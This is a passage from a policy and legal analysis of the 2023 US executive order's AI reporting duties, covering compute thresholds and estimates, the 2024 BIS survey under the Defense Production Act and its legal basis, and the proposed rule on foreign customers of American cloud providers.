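| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
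| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 (doubtful) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 |

Only the two Grok models are clearly above the threshold. When developers do not publish the details of a run, Epoch AI estimates its compute from hardware, benchmark scores or hints in public statements. Estimates that it labels speculative could be off by a factor of 30 in either direction. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4 probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, so that model may not have crossed the threshold.

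GPT-4.5 may well have crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations, despite its lower figure, which Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) suggests in a note that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, which cost about $500 million. At Grok 4's price per operation, 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, so even half of Grok 4's budget would have been enough to pass the threshold.

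The estimates for Grok 4 are based largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague. Epoch AI calculates that the training run took 246 million H100-hours. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would have needed about 102 days.

In September 2026, Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings. But Epoch also estimated that the computing power used to train frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest runs had grown at that rate after Grok 4, one in mid-2026 would have used around 2.5 × 10^27 operations. Developers have very likely trained other models with more than 10^26 operations without publishing enough for outsiders to tell, and the 2023 order would have required them to report those runs to the government.

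Existing datacenters have enough computing capacity to pass the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated for Epoch AI that Microsoft's Fairwater datacenter in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month using 16-bit arithmetic. That is almost 5 × 10^26 operations a month, enough to pass the threshold about every six days. By November 2026 the largest known datacenter, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, or about 15 times that of the smallest cluster the order covered. If all of it worked on one model at 40% of full speed, it would reach 10^26 operations in under two days.

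### Computing power as a trigger

In its comment to BIS, the Center for Data Innovation objected to thresholds based on computing power. It called computing power a "poor measure" of risk, because a model that took a great deal of it might be harmless while a more efficient one could be dangerous. It proposed thresholds based on performance instead, which BIS would adjust as AI improved. It also pointed out that another part of the Commerce Department, the AI Safety Institute at NIST, had published draft guidelines in July 2024 that recommended judging a model's risks by its capabilities.

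Some later evidence supports the objection. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI attributes this to post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from its main body of data (pre-training). Developers used to use about a hundred times as much computing power for pre-training as for post-training. From about September 2024, new methods for training models to reason made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training computing power. A company that would once have needed 2 × 10^26 operations could then use about 2 × 10^25 and would not have to report the run.

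The models above the threshold were not always the most capable, either. Grok 4 had more pre-training than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller, according to the news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

It has also become harder to decide what belongs in the total. Post-training is still training, so the order's wording probably covered it. But a developer can use a large model to write training data for a small one, and the order did not specify whether the large model's operations counted toward the small one's total. The order also did not cover inference, the computing a finished model does when someone uses it. A model can often solve harder problems without further training if it works longer on each one. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing laws and orders that set training thresholds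 and finds that none imposes any duty tied to inference. It concludes that the thresholds are still useful for identifying models that may be highly capable.

The main argument for a threshold based on computing power is that developers can calculate the amount in advance, from the number of chips they have reserved and the time they expect to use them, so they can notify the government early. A performance threshold would not allow this, and it would also require an agreed test and a passing score. The order's definition refers to "high levels of performance" but sets no score, so a developer could not have used it to work out whether to report.

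Computing power is also a reasonable guide to performance, at least for ordinary language models. When Epoch AI estimated the computing power used to train such models from their benchmark scores alone, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 because the relationship might be different for them. The Center for Data Innovation's objection is strongest for these models.

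A training run at the threshold of 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, more than most startups and universities could spend, so the paperwork fell on companies that could easily afford it. A lower threshold would have covered more of the efficient models, but also many more companies. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, by the end of 2028.

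*Training Compute Thresholds* defends computing power only as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, and considers that the order used it this way. This is a good answer to the complaint that the filter catches large but harmless models, since their developers would only have had to fill in a form. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that the filter misses small but dangerous models, because nobody would then look at them more closely. The order made up for this only in biology, and even there the advocacy group Encode AI warned the Commerce Department that models well below the thresholds could be at least as risky as those above them.

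Encode AI wanted the department to revise the thresholds twice a year. The order required updates "as needed on a regular basis" but set no schedule. Over time, a fixed threshold stops applying only to the most powerful models. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its projections for 2027 ranged from about 10 models in a more cautious scenario to 80 in a more aggressive one.

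In its September 2024 proposal, BIS made one change to the cluster threshold, raising the required networking speed to 300 gigabits per second. It kept the figures of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters (law firm Akin Gump, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, 2024).

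## January 2024: the first mandatory survey and the dispute over its legal basis

BIS sent its mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline in the 2023 order. The survey is the only compulsory collection the government is known to have made under the order. According to BIS's later notice in the Federal Register, it went to "companies identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models". BIS did not name the companies or explain how it identified them.

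A cloud company that owned a reportable cluster but trained no models of its own would not fit this description. If BIS surveyed only developers, its information about clusters came from the same companies whose training plans it was supposed to check using that information.

No public account of the survey reproduces the questions. BIS said the answers responded to section 4.2(a) of the order, so the questions presumably followed the duties listed there.

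### What officials announced

On the day the survey went out, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at an event held by Stanford University's Hoover Institution that companies would have to tell the department "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data "so we can review it". Read literally, this would have covered even a startup's smallest model, whereas the order's general threshold was 10^26 operations. According to the news report *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*, Raimondo did not say when the requirement would take effect. She also said the department had its authority "because of the president", which is only partly right, since Congress created the power and the president delegated it.

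Lawyers had little other information. The law firm Akin told clients in *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), published the same day, that the administration was still preparing to use the DPA. The firm also listed the ownership of training data among the things companies would have to report, although the order specified the ownership of model weights.

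The White House gave its own account in a fact sheet on 29 January, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). It said the government had used the DPA to "compel" developers of the most powerful systems to report vital information, "especially AI safety test results". They also had to report large computing clusters. The fact sheet listed the proposal on foreign customers of cloud companies as a separate item, which did not mention the DPA. The Commerce Department repeated the claims about developers on social media.

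For more than seven months, the public had only these statements. Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI tracked how agencies were carrying out the order and marked a requirement as implemented only if there was enough public evidence apart from White House fact sheets. The White House considered the reporting requirements implemented, but the researchers listed them as "in progress", noting that the department had not said which companies had to comply and that Raimondo had not explicitly mentioned clusters. They had found no further conclusive evidence by 31 May 2024. BIS confirmed the date of the survey in September, in its proposal for quarterly reports.

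### A standing approval for industrial surveys

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs OMB's approval before it puts the same questions to ten or more people. Nobody can be penalized for ignoring a survey that needs a valid OMB number but lacks one. This could have been a problem for BIS, which had 90 days to act, because approval for a new survey can take a long time.

BIS already had a standing approval for industrial surveys, number 0694-0119, which was more than twenty years old. A Department of Commerce notice (2002) used the same number when BIS was still called the Bureau of Export Administration. *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, BIS's 2025 supporting statement to OMB, describes a "fast-track" arrangement that spares BIS from obtaining a separate authorization for each survey. It lists five surveys that BIS had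 conducted since OMB last extended the approval. One, a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment", is undated but is almost certainly the January 2024 survey. The other four covered drug ingredients, flu vaccines, older types of computer chips and microelectronics in general.

The AI survey was an odd fit for the approval, under which BIS expects to survey about 28,000 companies a year, mostly on ordinary business matters, at an average of 11 hours each. Some of these surveys may include "a few non-standard questions". A survey that followed the 2023 order would have consisted largely of such questions, including whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

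Another agency usually requests the surveys, but the president ordered the AI survey. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industrial Base Assessments* says that the agency also conducts surveys directed by Congress and by executive orders.

An ordinary survey leads to a final report within 12 to 18 months of the request. On that schedule, a report on frontier AI would have been due between January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order, and July 2025. BIS does not appear to have published one, though it did publish an initial report from its microelectronics survey.

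### Public traces of the answers

The main public account of the companies' answers is one sentence in the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), a fact sheet for the order's first anniversary. The White House said that the companies had notified the Commerce Department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they possessed. More than one company therefore answered, and the answers covered the order's main subjects, but the statement does not establish that any company had passed a threshold.

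Companies can only red-team models that exist, and no publicly known model had used more than 10^26 operations by then. The red-team results must therefore have concerned models unknown to the public, models that had used less computing power, or biological models, which had a lower threshold. Most likely, some companies reported on models below the general threshold, either because BIS had asked about them or because the companies volunteered the information.

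BIS already had the survey answers when it estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, so it should have been able to give a narrower range. It may have wanted to protect the answers, although a count alone would have revealed little. BIS cited a public analysis by Epoch AI, rather than its own survey, to support its statement that the threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use".

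No developer is known to have published its response, although section 705(d) would not have prevented it from doing so. Official reviews provide no further information. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how agencies had carried out 13 of the order's requirements and found all of them fully implemented. Those requirements concerned the management of AI and the hiring of AI staff, and did not include the reporting duties.

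Because the answers are confidential, outsiders cannot know how many companies received the survey, whether all of them answered in full, whether any test result alarmed BIS, or whether the answers changed any government decision. The proposal for quarterly reports does not show that the answers did, because the order had called for continuing reports from the start. BIS's notice explained at length how the government could use such information, but gave no example of the government using the information it already had.

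By October 2024 the AI Safety Institute had begun testing new models under agreements with two leading developers, so officials had a source of similar information besides the mandatory reports. A government decision that clearly depended on a model's test results would therefore not prove that officials had used the reports.

Critics of the survey proposed changes that might have made some of this public. In *Preventing Abuse of the Defense Production Act*, a letter for a March 2024 House hearing on the DPA, Schmidt and Kimbrell (2024) asked Congress to require every agency with DPA powers to list its actions on a dedicated website, and to require inspectors general to review those actions every year. They wrote for the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market advocacy group that opposed the AI reporting duties altogether. An inspector general could have established whether BIS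 used the survey answers, without making the answers public.

### The government's case

To use its power under section 705(a) to study industry, BIS had to connect commercial AI models to the national defense. It reasoned that some defense products already used AI, and that large general-purpose models could help them work in more environments and respond to unexpected signals. Other countries were building such models into their defenses, so American manufacturers would have to do the same to remain competitive. On this view, what the defense industry can supply depends partly on how many companies develop the models and how reliable and secure the models are.

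The best independent analysis of this argument came before BIS had published the argument. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) examined eleven groups of legal powers and ranked the DPA as the most useful. The order did not specify which part of the DPA it relied on, but they concluded that it was mainly section 705, since the order's phrase "information, reports, or records" closely follows that section's wording.

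They also found support for the connection to defense. In 2022 a White House science council had listed next-generation AI and safe AI among technologies that might matter to national security, and the Defense Department was treating AI as critical. The Commerce Department had also studied the American AI industry in 1994.

However, BIS's argument differed from the one officials had used in January. The White House had listed the survey under managing risks to safety and security, and had not mentioned the defense industry. In September, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) said that the reports would help the department assess "defense-relevant capabilities". Lawyers at Covington suggested in Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024) that BIS might have stressed national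 security for a practical reason connected with the legal basis of its proposal.

The change could have mattered in a lawsuit, because courts generally judge an agency's action by the reasons it gave when it acted. If a company had challenged the January survey, BIS would have had to rely on whatever it told recipients at the time, and its letters to them are not public.

### War, emergency and shortage

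Some critics argued that the DPA was for emergencies. At a House budget hearing in June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told Raimondo that the act was meant to secure munitions in wartime. He said that the United States had not declared war and that the AI companies had nothing to do with the defense supply chain. Raimondo replied that defense now depended on technology such as AI, semiconductors, data centers, satellites and drones, as well as on tanks and missiles.

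The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) called this an evasion. The group argued that the act exists to increase production when critical defense articles run short, and that there was neither a shortage of AI nor an attempt to increase its production.

This is the weakest of the objections, because section 705(a) does not require a war, an emergency or a shortage. Bullock and colleagues make the same point about emergencies. The section also covers companies that sell nothing to the military. A shortage cannot be a condition for an industry study, since a common reason for the study is to find out whether there is one. The critics' description fits Titles I and III of the act much better, which are about directing and expanding production.

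### Supply and safety

A more serious objection is that the DPA secures supplies and does not regulate safety. Utah's attorney general, Sean Reyes, led 20 states in a letter to Raimondo arguing that the act allows the government to promote and prioritize production, "not to gatekeep and regulate emerging technologies" (quoted in Schmidt and Kimbrell).

A company that answered the survey could train and release any model it liked, however bad the test results, so "gatekeep" does not describe the reporting duties. Raimondo had promised to review the safety data, but neither she nor BIS had claimed that section 705 gave them the power to stop a model.

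Ashley Mehra, then a law student at Yale, made a more careful version of the argument in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), written for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. She accepted that section 705(a) gives the president wide discretion over reporting, but argued that the information must serve the act's main purpose of making sure that critical goods and services are available for national defense. In her view, the order rested on vague concerns about ethics, transparency and algorithmic bias, and the reports seemed designed to help the government write future regulations.

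Part of this criticism relies on the wrong sections of the order. Mehra quotes passages about fraud, bias and the labeling of AI content from the opening sections, which set out the order's general aims. Section 4.2(a) has its own statement of purpose, which refers to the continuous availability of reliable AI, national defense and critical infrastructure. Her suspicion about future regulation is harder to dismiss, given how the White House had presented the survey. Still, a study that is properly about the defense industry is not unlawful just because officials might also learn something useful for writing regulations.

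Bullock and colleagues answered the broader objection by arguing that safety testing is part of a sophisticated manufacturing process, like injection molding or computer-controlled machining. They doubted that a court would find a dangerous new technology's security flaws irrelevant to an act whose purpose is national security. BIS had also asked about security before, in a 2018 study of suppliers for the Air Force's C-17 transport plane. More than ten pages of its report analyzed the suppliers' spending on physical security and cybersecurity.

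This argument works well for most of what the order required, because a military buyer needs to know whether a model fails unpredictably or whether an intruder could tamper with it. It works less well for tests of whether a model would help terrorists acquire biological weapons, because a model that would do so could still work very well as part of a radar system.

BIS answered that the test results would help the government decide whether to invest in the defense industry to counteract such dangers. This argument takes more steps than the others, and a court might have found it strained. BIS could have argued more directly from the DPA's definition of national defense, which includes homeland security and preparation for emergencies, even those that people cause. A biological weapons attack is clearly such an emergency. But the government would still have needed to explain how it might use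 the test results under the DPA, for example to order vaccines or protective equipment.

### A study or a standing duty

Bullock and colleagues thought the critics' public arguments were legally doubtful, but were concerned that the order's reporting duties had no end date, whereas BIS's earlier surveys had captured the state of an industry at a particular time. The researchers called this unusual and thought such an aggressive peacetime use of section 705 raised troubling questions about executive overreach. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) made a similar complaint in October 2024, when it asked BIS to withdraw its proposal for quarterly reports. It said the duties would be "ongoing and indefinite" and would put proprietary information at risk.

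The wording of section 705(a) supports the government here. It lets the president "require such reports and the keeping of such records" as are necessary or appropriate, which easily covers repeated reports. Congress added in 2003 that the power "includes" industry studies, so studies are only one example of what the government may do.

The act's policy of continuously assessing industry, even in peacetime, also gives the survey some legal support, but the wording limits that support. In the text on GovInfo, the government's document site, the policy applies to agencies "responsible for national defense acquisition", which describes the Defense Department better than Commerce. The passage also concerns whether industry can meet production requirements, and it mentions suppliers, materials and skilled labor.

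The critics have some historical support. When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the act in 1992, he objected that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" on the people who own and work in American businesses. Bullock and colleagues quote this objection as a sign of how unusual the AI duties were, but note that it is not binding. It has also carried less weight since 2003, when Congress expressly authorized the kind of study Bush had opposed.

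The objection hardly affects the January survey. BIS had been sending one-time surveys to industries for decades, and its September notice treated this one as complete, proposing that companies report only what had changed since then. A challenge to the order's continuing duties, or to the quarterly rule, would have been more likely to succeed.

### Whether the question needed Congress

Schmidt and Kimbrell argued that if AI development needed such broad and significant oversight, Congress should legislate it. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* also called on Congress to reexamine how presidents were using the act.

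Mehra made this a legal argument by invoking the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that courts should hesitate to read a major economic or political power into a statute unless Congress clearly granted it. She argued that the power to impose the reporting duties might qualify as major, because companies would need specialized staff to comply and might have to delay their products. As evidence of political importance, she cited the 694 AI bills that 45 states had considered in 2024.

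The economic part of the argument is weak. Mehra acknowledged that she had no figures for the cost. BIS thought that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and the reports would have been a minor expense for any company that could afford such large training runs. A confidential survey of a few companies is not necessarily a major political question, even though the regulation of AI is. The doctrine would be a much greater obstacle to a government that tried to license AI models under the DPA, and Bullock and colleagues agreed that a full licensing system would probably need new legislation.

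Mehra's other precedents are of limited use. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills. The government had admitted that it did not meet the conditions of the statutes that allowed seizures, one of which was the DPA itself. BIS, by contrast, was relying on a power that the act plainly contains. Mehra also cites *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996) for the principle that an executive order needs a close enough connection, or "nexus", to the purposes of the statute behind it. The appeals court in Washington struck down President Clinton's order in that case because it conflicted with federal labor law, not because it lacked a nexus. But the principle is sound, and the legality of the AI duties would probably have depended on it.

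A court would have deferred less to BIS's reading of the statute than in earlier decades, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024 that judges must decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. But judges must still respect discretion that Congress has expressly granted, and section 705(a) allows the president to demand what is necessary or appropriate "in his discretion".

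In the last part of her paper, Mehra concedes that courts would probably defer to President Trump if he ordered AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Such an order would need a concrete connection to national defense, a specific threat and measures tied to tangible defense needs. She also suggests that the president could use the DPA to make developers evaluate and train their models to counter cyberattacks. That would be far more intrusive than section 4.2, which did not require any company to test or change a model. If she is right, the government could lawfully have collected at least the security information in the survey, provided it gave the right reasons.

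### The First Amendment

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. None of the main critics developed a compelled-speech argument against the AI reporting duties. The 20 states came closest when they wrote that any regulation of AI must protect against "government censorship", but they did not explain how requiring reports to BIS would amount to censorship.

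A developer could have made a better argument after August 2024, when the federal appeals court for California and other western states decided *NetChoice v. Bonta*. The court upheld an order blocking a state law that required online companies to report on how their services might expose children to harmful material. The reports would have been confidential, but the court thought the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies express opinions about what content was harmful and pressed them to restrict it.

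Most of the 2023 order's requirements were different because they called for facts that governments routinely require businesses to report, such as the location of a cluster, the owner of a set of model weights and the score on a test. The closest parallel is the order's request for tests of whether a model could be used "to influence real or virtual events". If BIS had asked a company to judge whether its model's political writing was too persuasive, the company would have had a serious objection. Nothing public indicates that BIS did so.

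### No ruling, and a new proposal in 2026

No court is known to have ruled on the AI reporting duties. Bullock and colleagues wrote in July 2024 that nobody had yet filed a lawsuit. The groups that objected most strongly would have had trouble bringing one, since a plaintiff in federal court must show an injury of its own and BIS had not asked advocacy groups or states to report anything. The companies that received the survey could have sued, but only publicly, over a confidential form that took little effort to fill in. After President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, there was no continuing duty to challenge.

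The legal question came up again in the spring of 2026, when the Trump administration considered a system for reviewing frontier models before their release. Anthropic had held back a model called Mythos because it was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person 20 hours. In May, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in the Lawfare article *Kicking the Tires* that the DPA was an unlikely basis for making such reviews compulsory. They described Title VII as a "potpourri" of provisions that help administer the act, and thought its power to collect information was meant for finding weak points in supply chains. They recommended voluntary testing instead.

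President Biden's order used the DPA to require companies to report the results of tests on AI models. Ball and Frazier say it required the testing itself. The difference matters for their argument because Section 705(a) clearly allows the government to ask what a company's own tests found. For a model like Mythos, the connection to defense would also be easier to show than it was in 2024, because the act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure.

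The government's authority to make a company hand over the model itself is more doubtful. Section 705(a) allows the government to inspect "property" as well as books and records, and a lawyer could argue that model weights are property. But the section has no provision for delaying a product's release, so the power to inspect a model would not let the government keep it off the market until the inspection is finished.

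## January 2024: the proposed reports on foreign customers of American cloud companies

Under the DPA, developers and cluster owners reported on their own models and machines. In January 2024 the Commerce Department also proposed requiring American cloud companies to report on their foreign customers. Whenever a foreign person rented computing power to train a large AI model, the cloud company would have had to identify the customer and describe the training run. The proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the president control transactions with foreigners during a declared national emergency.

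BIS ran both schemes and published the proposal three days after it sent out the survey, so the two are easy to confuse. Companies had to answer the survey, but the proposal never became a final rule. In July 2026, the eCFR's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* listed rules on connected vehicles where the cloud rules would have gone.

### Renting computing power

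A company that needs servers can buy or rent them. In the basic form of rental, called infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the provider owns and maintains the machines, and the customer runs its own programs on them over the internet. A small customer may share a machine with others, while an AI laboratory may rent thousands of whole machines.

Some customers rent computing capacity from a reseller that has an account with a cloud company. The cloud company knows who the reseller is but may not know who is using its machines.

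Renting also avoids controls on exporting chips. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but export controls apply when a chip leaves the country or changes hands abroad. They don't apply when a Chinese laboratory rents chips in a Virginia data center. Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* described the cloud proposal as extending to cloud computing the government's strategy of denying critical technologies to malicious foreign actors. However, the reporting duty itself would not stop a laboratory from renting chips after the cloud company had reported it.

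### From hacking to AI training

The proposal was based on a national emergency over hacking, which President Obama declared on 1 April 2015 in an order freezing the property of people involved in serious cyberattacks from abroad. The emergency was still in force in March 2025, when a notice in the Federal Register (2025) listed the later orders that built on it.

President Trump signed *Executive Order 13984* (2021) on his last full day in office. Hackers were renting American servers, using them for attacks, then moving to new ones and destroying the evidence before investigators could obtain it. The order, which did not mention AI, told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien* (2021) said the order closed a "longstanding, critical, security loophole".

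The department asked for public comments that September but had not proposed a rule when President Biden signed the 2023 order. Section 4.2(c) of that order called for reports on foreign customers who trained large models, and section 4.2(d) extended the identity checks to foreign resellers. Section 4.2(e) gave the Secretary of Commerce the president's IEEPA powers for both purposes. The law firm Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) notes that the resulting proposal implemented orders from three administrations.

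AI training is only indirectly connected to the 2015 emergency. A hacker who rents a server uses it to attack someone, whereas a laboratory that trains a model builds something that might later help with an attack. This would have been a weak basis for banning the training but was a better one for requiring reports, because IEEPA expressly lets the president demand information about transactions in which foreigners have an interest.

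### Who would report, and about whom

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published in the Federal Register on 29 January, applied to any "United States person" offering IaaS. This included American resellers and the foreign branches of American companies, but not their foreign subsidiaries. A subsidiary that sold its parent's capacity might have counted as a foreign reseller. If the subsidiary owned a datacenter abroad, the scheme would probably not have covered its customers.

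The proposal defined a foreign person as anyone except a US citizen, a permanent resident, an organization formed under American law or a person located in the United States. It did not distinguish between allies and adversaries, so it treated a laboratory in Toronto the same as one in Beijing, and a customer did not have to do anything suspicious to be reported. WTTL's *BIS Cloud KYC Rule Proposed* quotes Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, as saying that the proposal put "foreign malicious cyber actors on notice", but most of the laboratories it covered would have been ordinary businesses.

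The proposal covered transactions "by, for, or on behalf of" a foreign person, and BIS gave examples that went beyond simple rentals:

- An American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in cloud credits, with reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train a covered model.
- An American company agrees to train a small model for a foreign customer, then finds during training that the model will meet the conditions after all. The transaction becomes reportable at that point.
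- An American company trains a model for a foreign customer on machines housed in someone else's building. The company doing the training reports it, not the owner of the building.

### Which training runs counted

Under the interim test in the 2023 order, as published in the Federal Register, a model counted only if it required more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster that met the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second. But under the DPA, a model or a cluster could be reportable on its own.

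The interim test was therefore narrower than the DPA test. If a foreign laboratory had trained a very large model slowly on a smaller cluster, the run would not have met the interim test, but an American developer would have had to report the same run under the DPA. The interim test also had no lower threshold for biological models, presumably because the emergency concerned cyberattacks.

BIS left these numbers out of the draft regulation. A model would count if it met technical conditions that the department would publish later, possibly including the computing power used for pre-training. Cloud companies therefore had to comment on a duty without knowing how many customers it would affect. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition could cover all sufficiently large models.

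BIS planned to set the conditions through interpretive rules, which agencies can issue without asking for public comment. But interpretive rules are supposed to explain existing duties, not create new ones, and BIS said these would be binding. A cloud company could have argued that BIS had to go through public notice and comment before setting a numerical threshold for who must report.

The definition of a covered model was also broader than the emergency. It listed disinformation among the malicious activities a model might assist, but the draft elsewhere defined malicious cyber activity as compromising computer systems or the information on them, which spreading disinformation does not require.

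### What the cloud company had to know

A provider would have had to report when it had "knowledge" of a covered transaction. BIS took the definition from its export regulations, where knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable and can be inferred from a person deliberately avoiding the facts. A company that rented out 100,000 chips for two months and deliberately avoided asking what they were for could therefore have been treated as having knowledge.

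Providers would have had to judge for themselves whether a customer was training a covered model, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini noted in *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*. They know how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, so they can calculate the largest possible training run. It is harder to tell whether the customer is training one large model, training many small ones or running a finished model for users.

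The draft would have required providers to describe to the department every year the tools they used to detect covered training runs, or to say that they had none. It did not expressly require them to monitor their customers' work.

### What went into a report

The introduction to the proposal mentioned only the customer's identifying details and the existence of the run. The draft regulation itself required much more. For the customer, it called for names, addresses, beneficial owners, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and the internet addresses used to access the account. For the training run, it called for:

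- the estimated number of operations;
- the expected start and completion dates;
- information on training practices, including the type of AI chip;
- the policies for storing the model weights securely and controlling access to them; and
- any security incident in the previous four years that had led to unauthorized access to model weights or source code.

It did not ask for red-team results, which made up much of the DPA reports.

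A provider would know the payment details and the type of chip, but it would have to ask the customer about past break-ins. It would then have to certify that the whole report was "true, correct, and complete". BIS estimated that a report would take 20 minutes on average, which seems optimistic.

The provider had to file within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of learning that the transaction was covered. It also had 15 days to answer any follow-up request or to correct a mistake after discovering it.

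### Resellers, identity checks and penalties

American providers would have had to collect the same reports from their foreign resellers and pass them on to the department. BIS had little direct power over a company in Singapore or Dubai, so the proposal relied on the reseller's need for American machines. If a reseller broke the reporting rules and did not fix the problem, the provider would have had to suspend service to it.

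The identity checks applied to far more customers than the AI reports did. Each provider needed a written program for finding out which customers were foreign and verifying who they were before opening an account. The checks also covered beneficial owners, meaning people who substantially controlled a customer or owned at least 25 percent of it. Providers had to keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used, and make sure their foreign resellers ran similar programs.

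If a provider had a good program for preventing abuse, BIS could exempt it from the identity checks, but not from the reports on AI training.

The Secretary could also restrict or ban accounts for particular foreigners, or for people in a particular country, because of malicious cyber activity, but not just because they had trained a large model. The department could still have used the reports to decide which providers to examine, and then reviewed a transaction under its separate powers over technology supply chains.

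The penalties were much heavier than under the DPA, where the maximum fine is $10,000. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a rental worth $100 million, the maximum would be $200 million. A willful violation could bring a criminal fine of $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

### A laboratory rents through a reseller

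Suppose that a French laboratory rents 120,000 H100 chips in an Ohio datacenter through a reseller in Singapore. The chips form a single cluster. The laboratory plans to use them for 40 days, or about 3.46 million seconds, at 40% of their full speed of about 10^15 operations per second:

120,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (3.46 × 10^6) ≈ 1.7 × 10^26 operations

The run meets both parts of the interim test. If the proposal had been in force with that test, the reports would have gone as follows:

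- Before opening the account, the reseller verifies the identity of the laboratory and its beneficial owners.
- On 1 March the laboratory signs the contract, with training due to start on 1 April. The signing is already a covered transaction.
- By 16 March the reseller sends its report to the American cloud company.
- By 31 March the cloud company files the report with the Commerce Department.
- If the department asks for more information on 10 April, the cloud company has until 25 April to provide it.

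The laboratory itself files nothing with the US government. In this case the department learns about the run just before it begins, but if training had started on the day of the signing, the report could have arrived when the run was three-quarters finished.

The cloud company would have had 30 days from the transaction to report, even if the reseller discovered later that the run was covered. A reseller that found out on 10 April would have had until 25 April to report, after the cloud company's own deadline had passed.

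For the report, the reseller would have to name its customer to its own supplier, the American cloud company, which might then offer the laboratory a better price. If the cloud company also developed AI models, it would receive a competitor's training schedule. The draft required providers to protect their customer records from outsiders and from employees who did not need them, but this might not have reassured a laboratory.

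The owner of the Ohio cluster would also have had to report it under the DPA duty to report large clusters. The government could then have held two reports about the same machines, each covered by different confidentiality rules.

### How secret the reports would have been

Section 705(d) did not cover the cloud reports, and the draft had no confidentiality clause for them, so their secrecy depended on other rules.

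The closest substitute was an existing regulation, 15 CFR 7.102, in the part of the code where BIS planned to put the new rules. Under that regulation, according to PocketLaw's *Confidentiality of information*, the department will not publicly release nonpublic information filed "under this part" except as the law requires. Read literally, this would have covered the cloud reports. But the regulation was written for the department's reviews of risky technology purchases, and the rule that created it, published in the Federal Register (2021), limited the whole part to certain transactions of that kind. When BIS later added its rules on connected vehicles, it stated that the confidentiality regulation applied to them, according to the eCFR. BIS would have been wise to do the same for the cloud reports.

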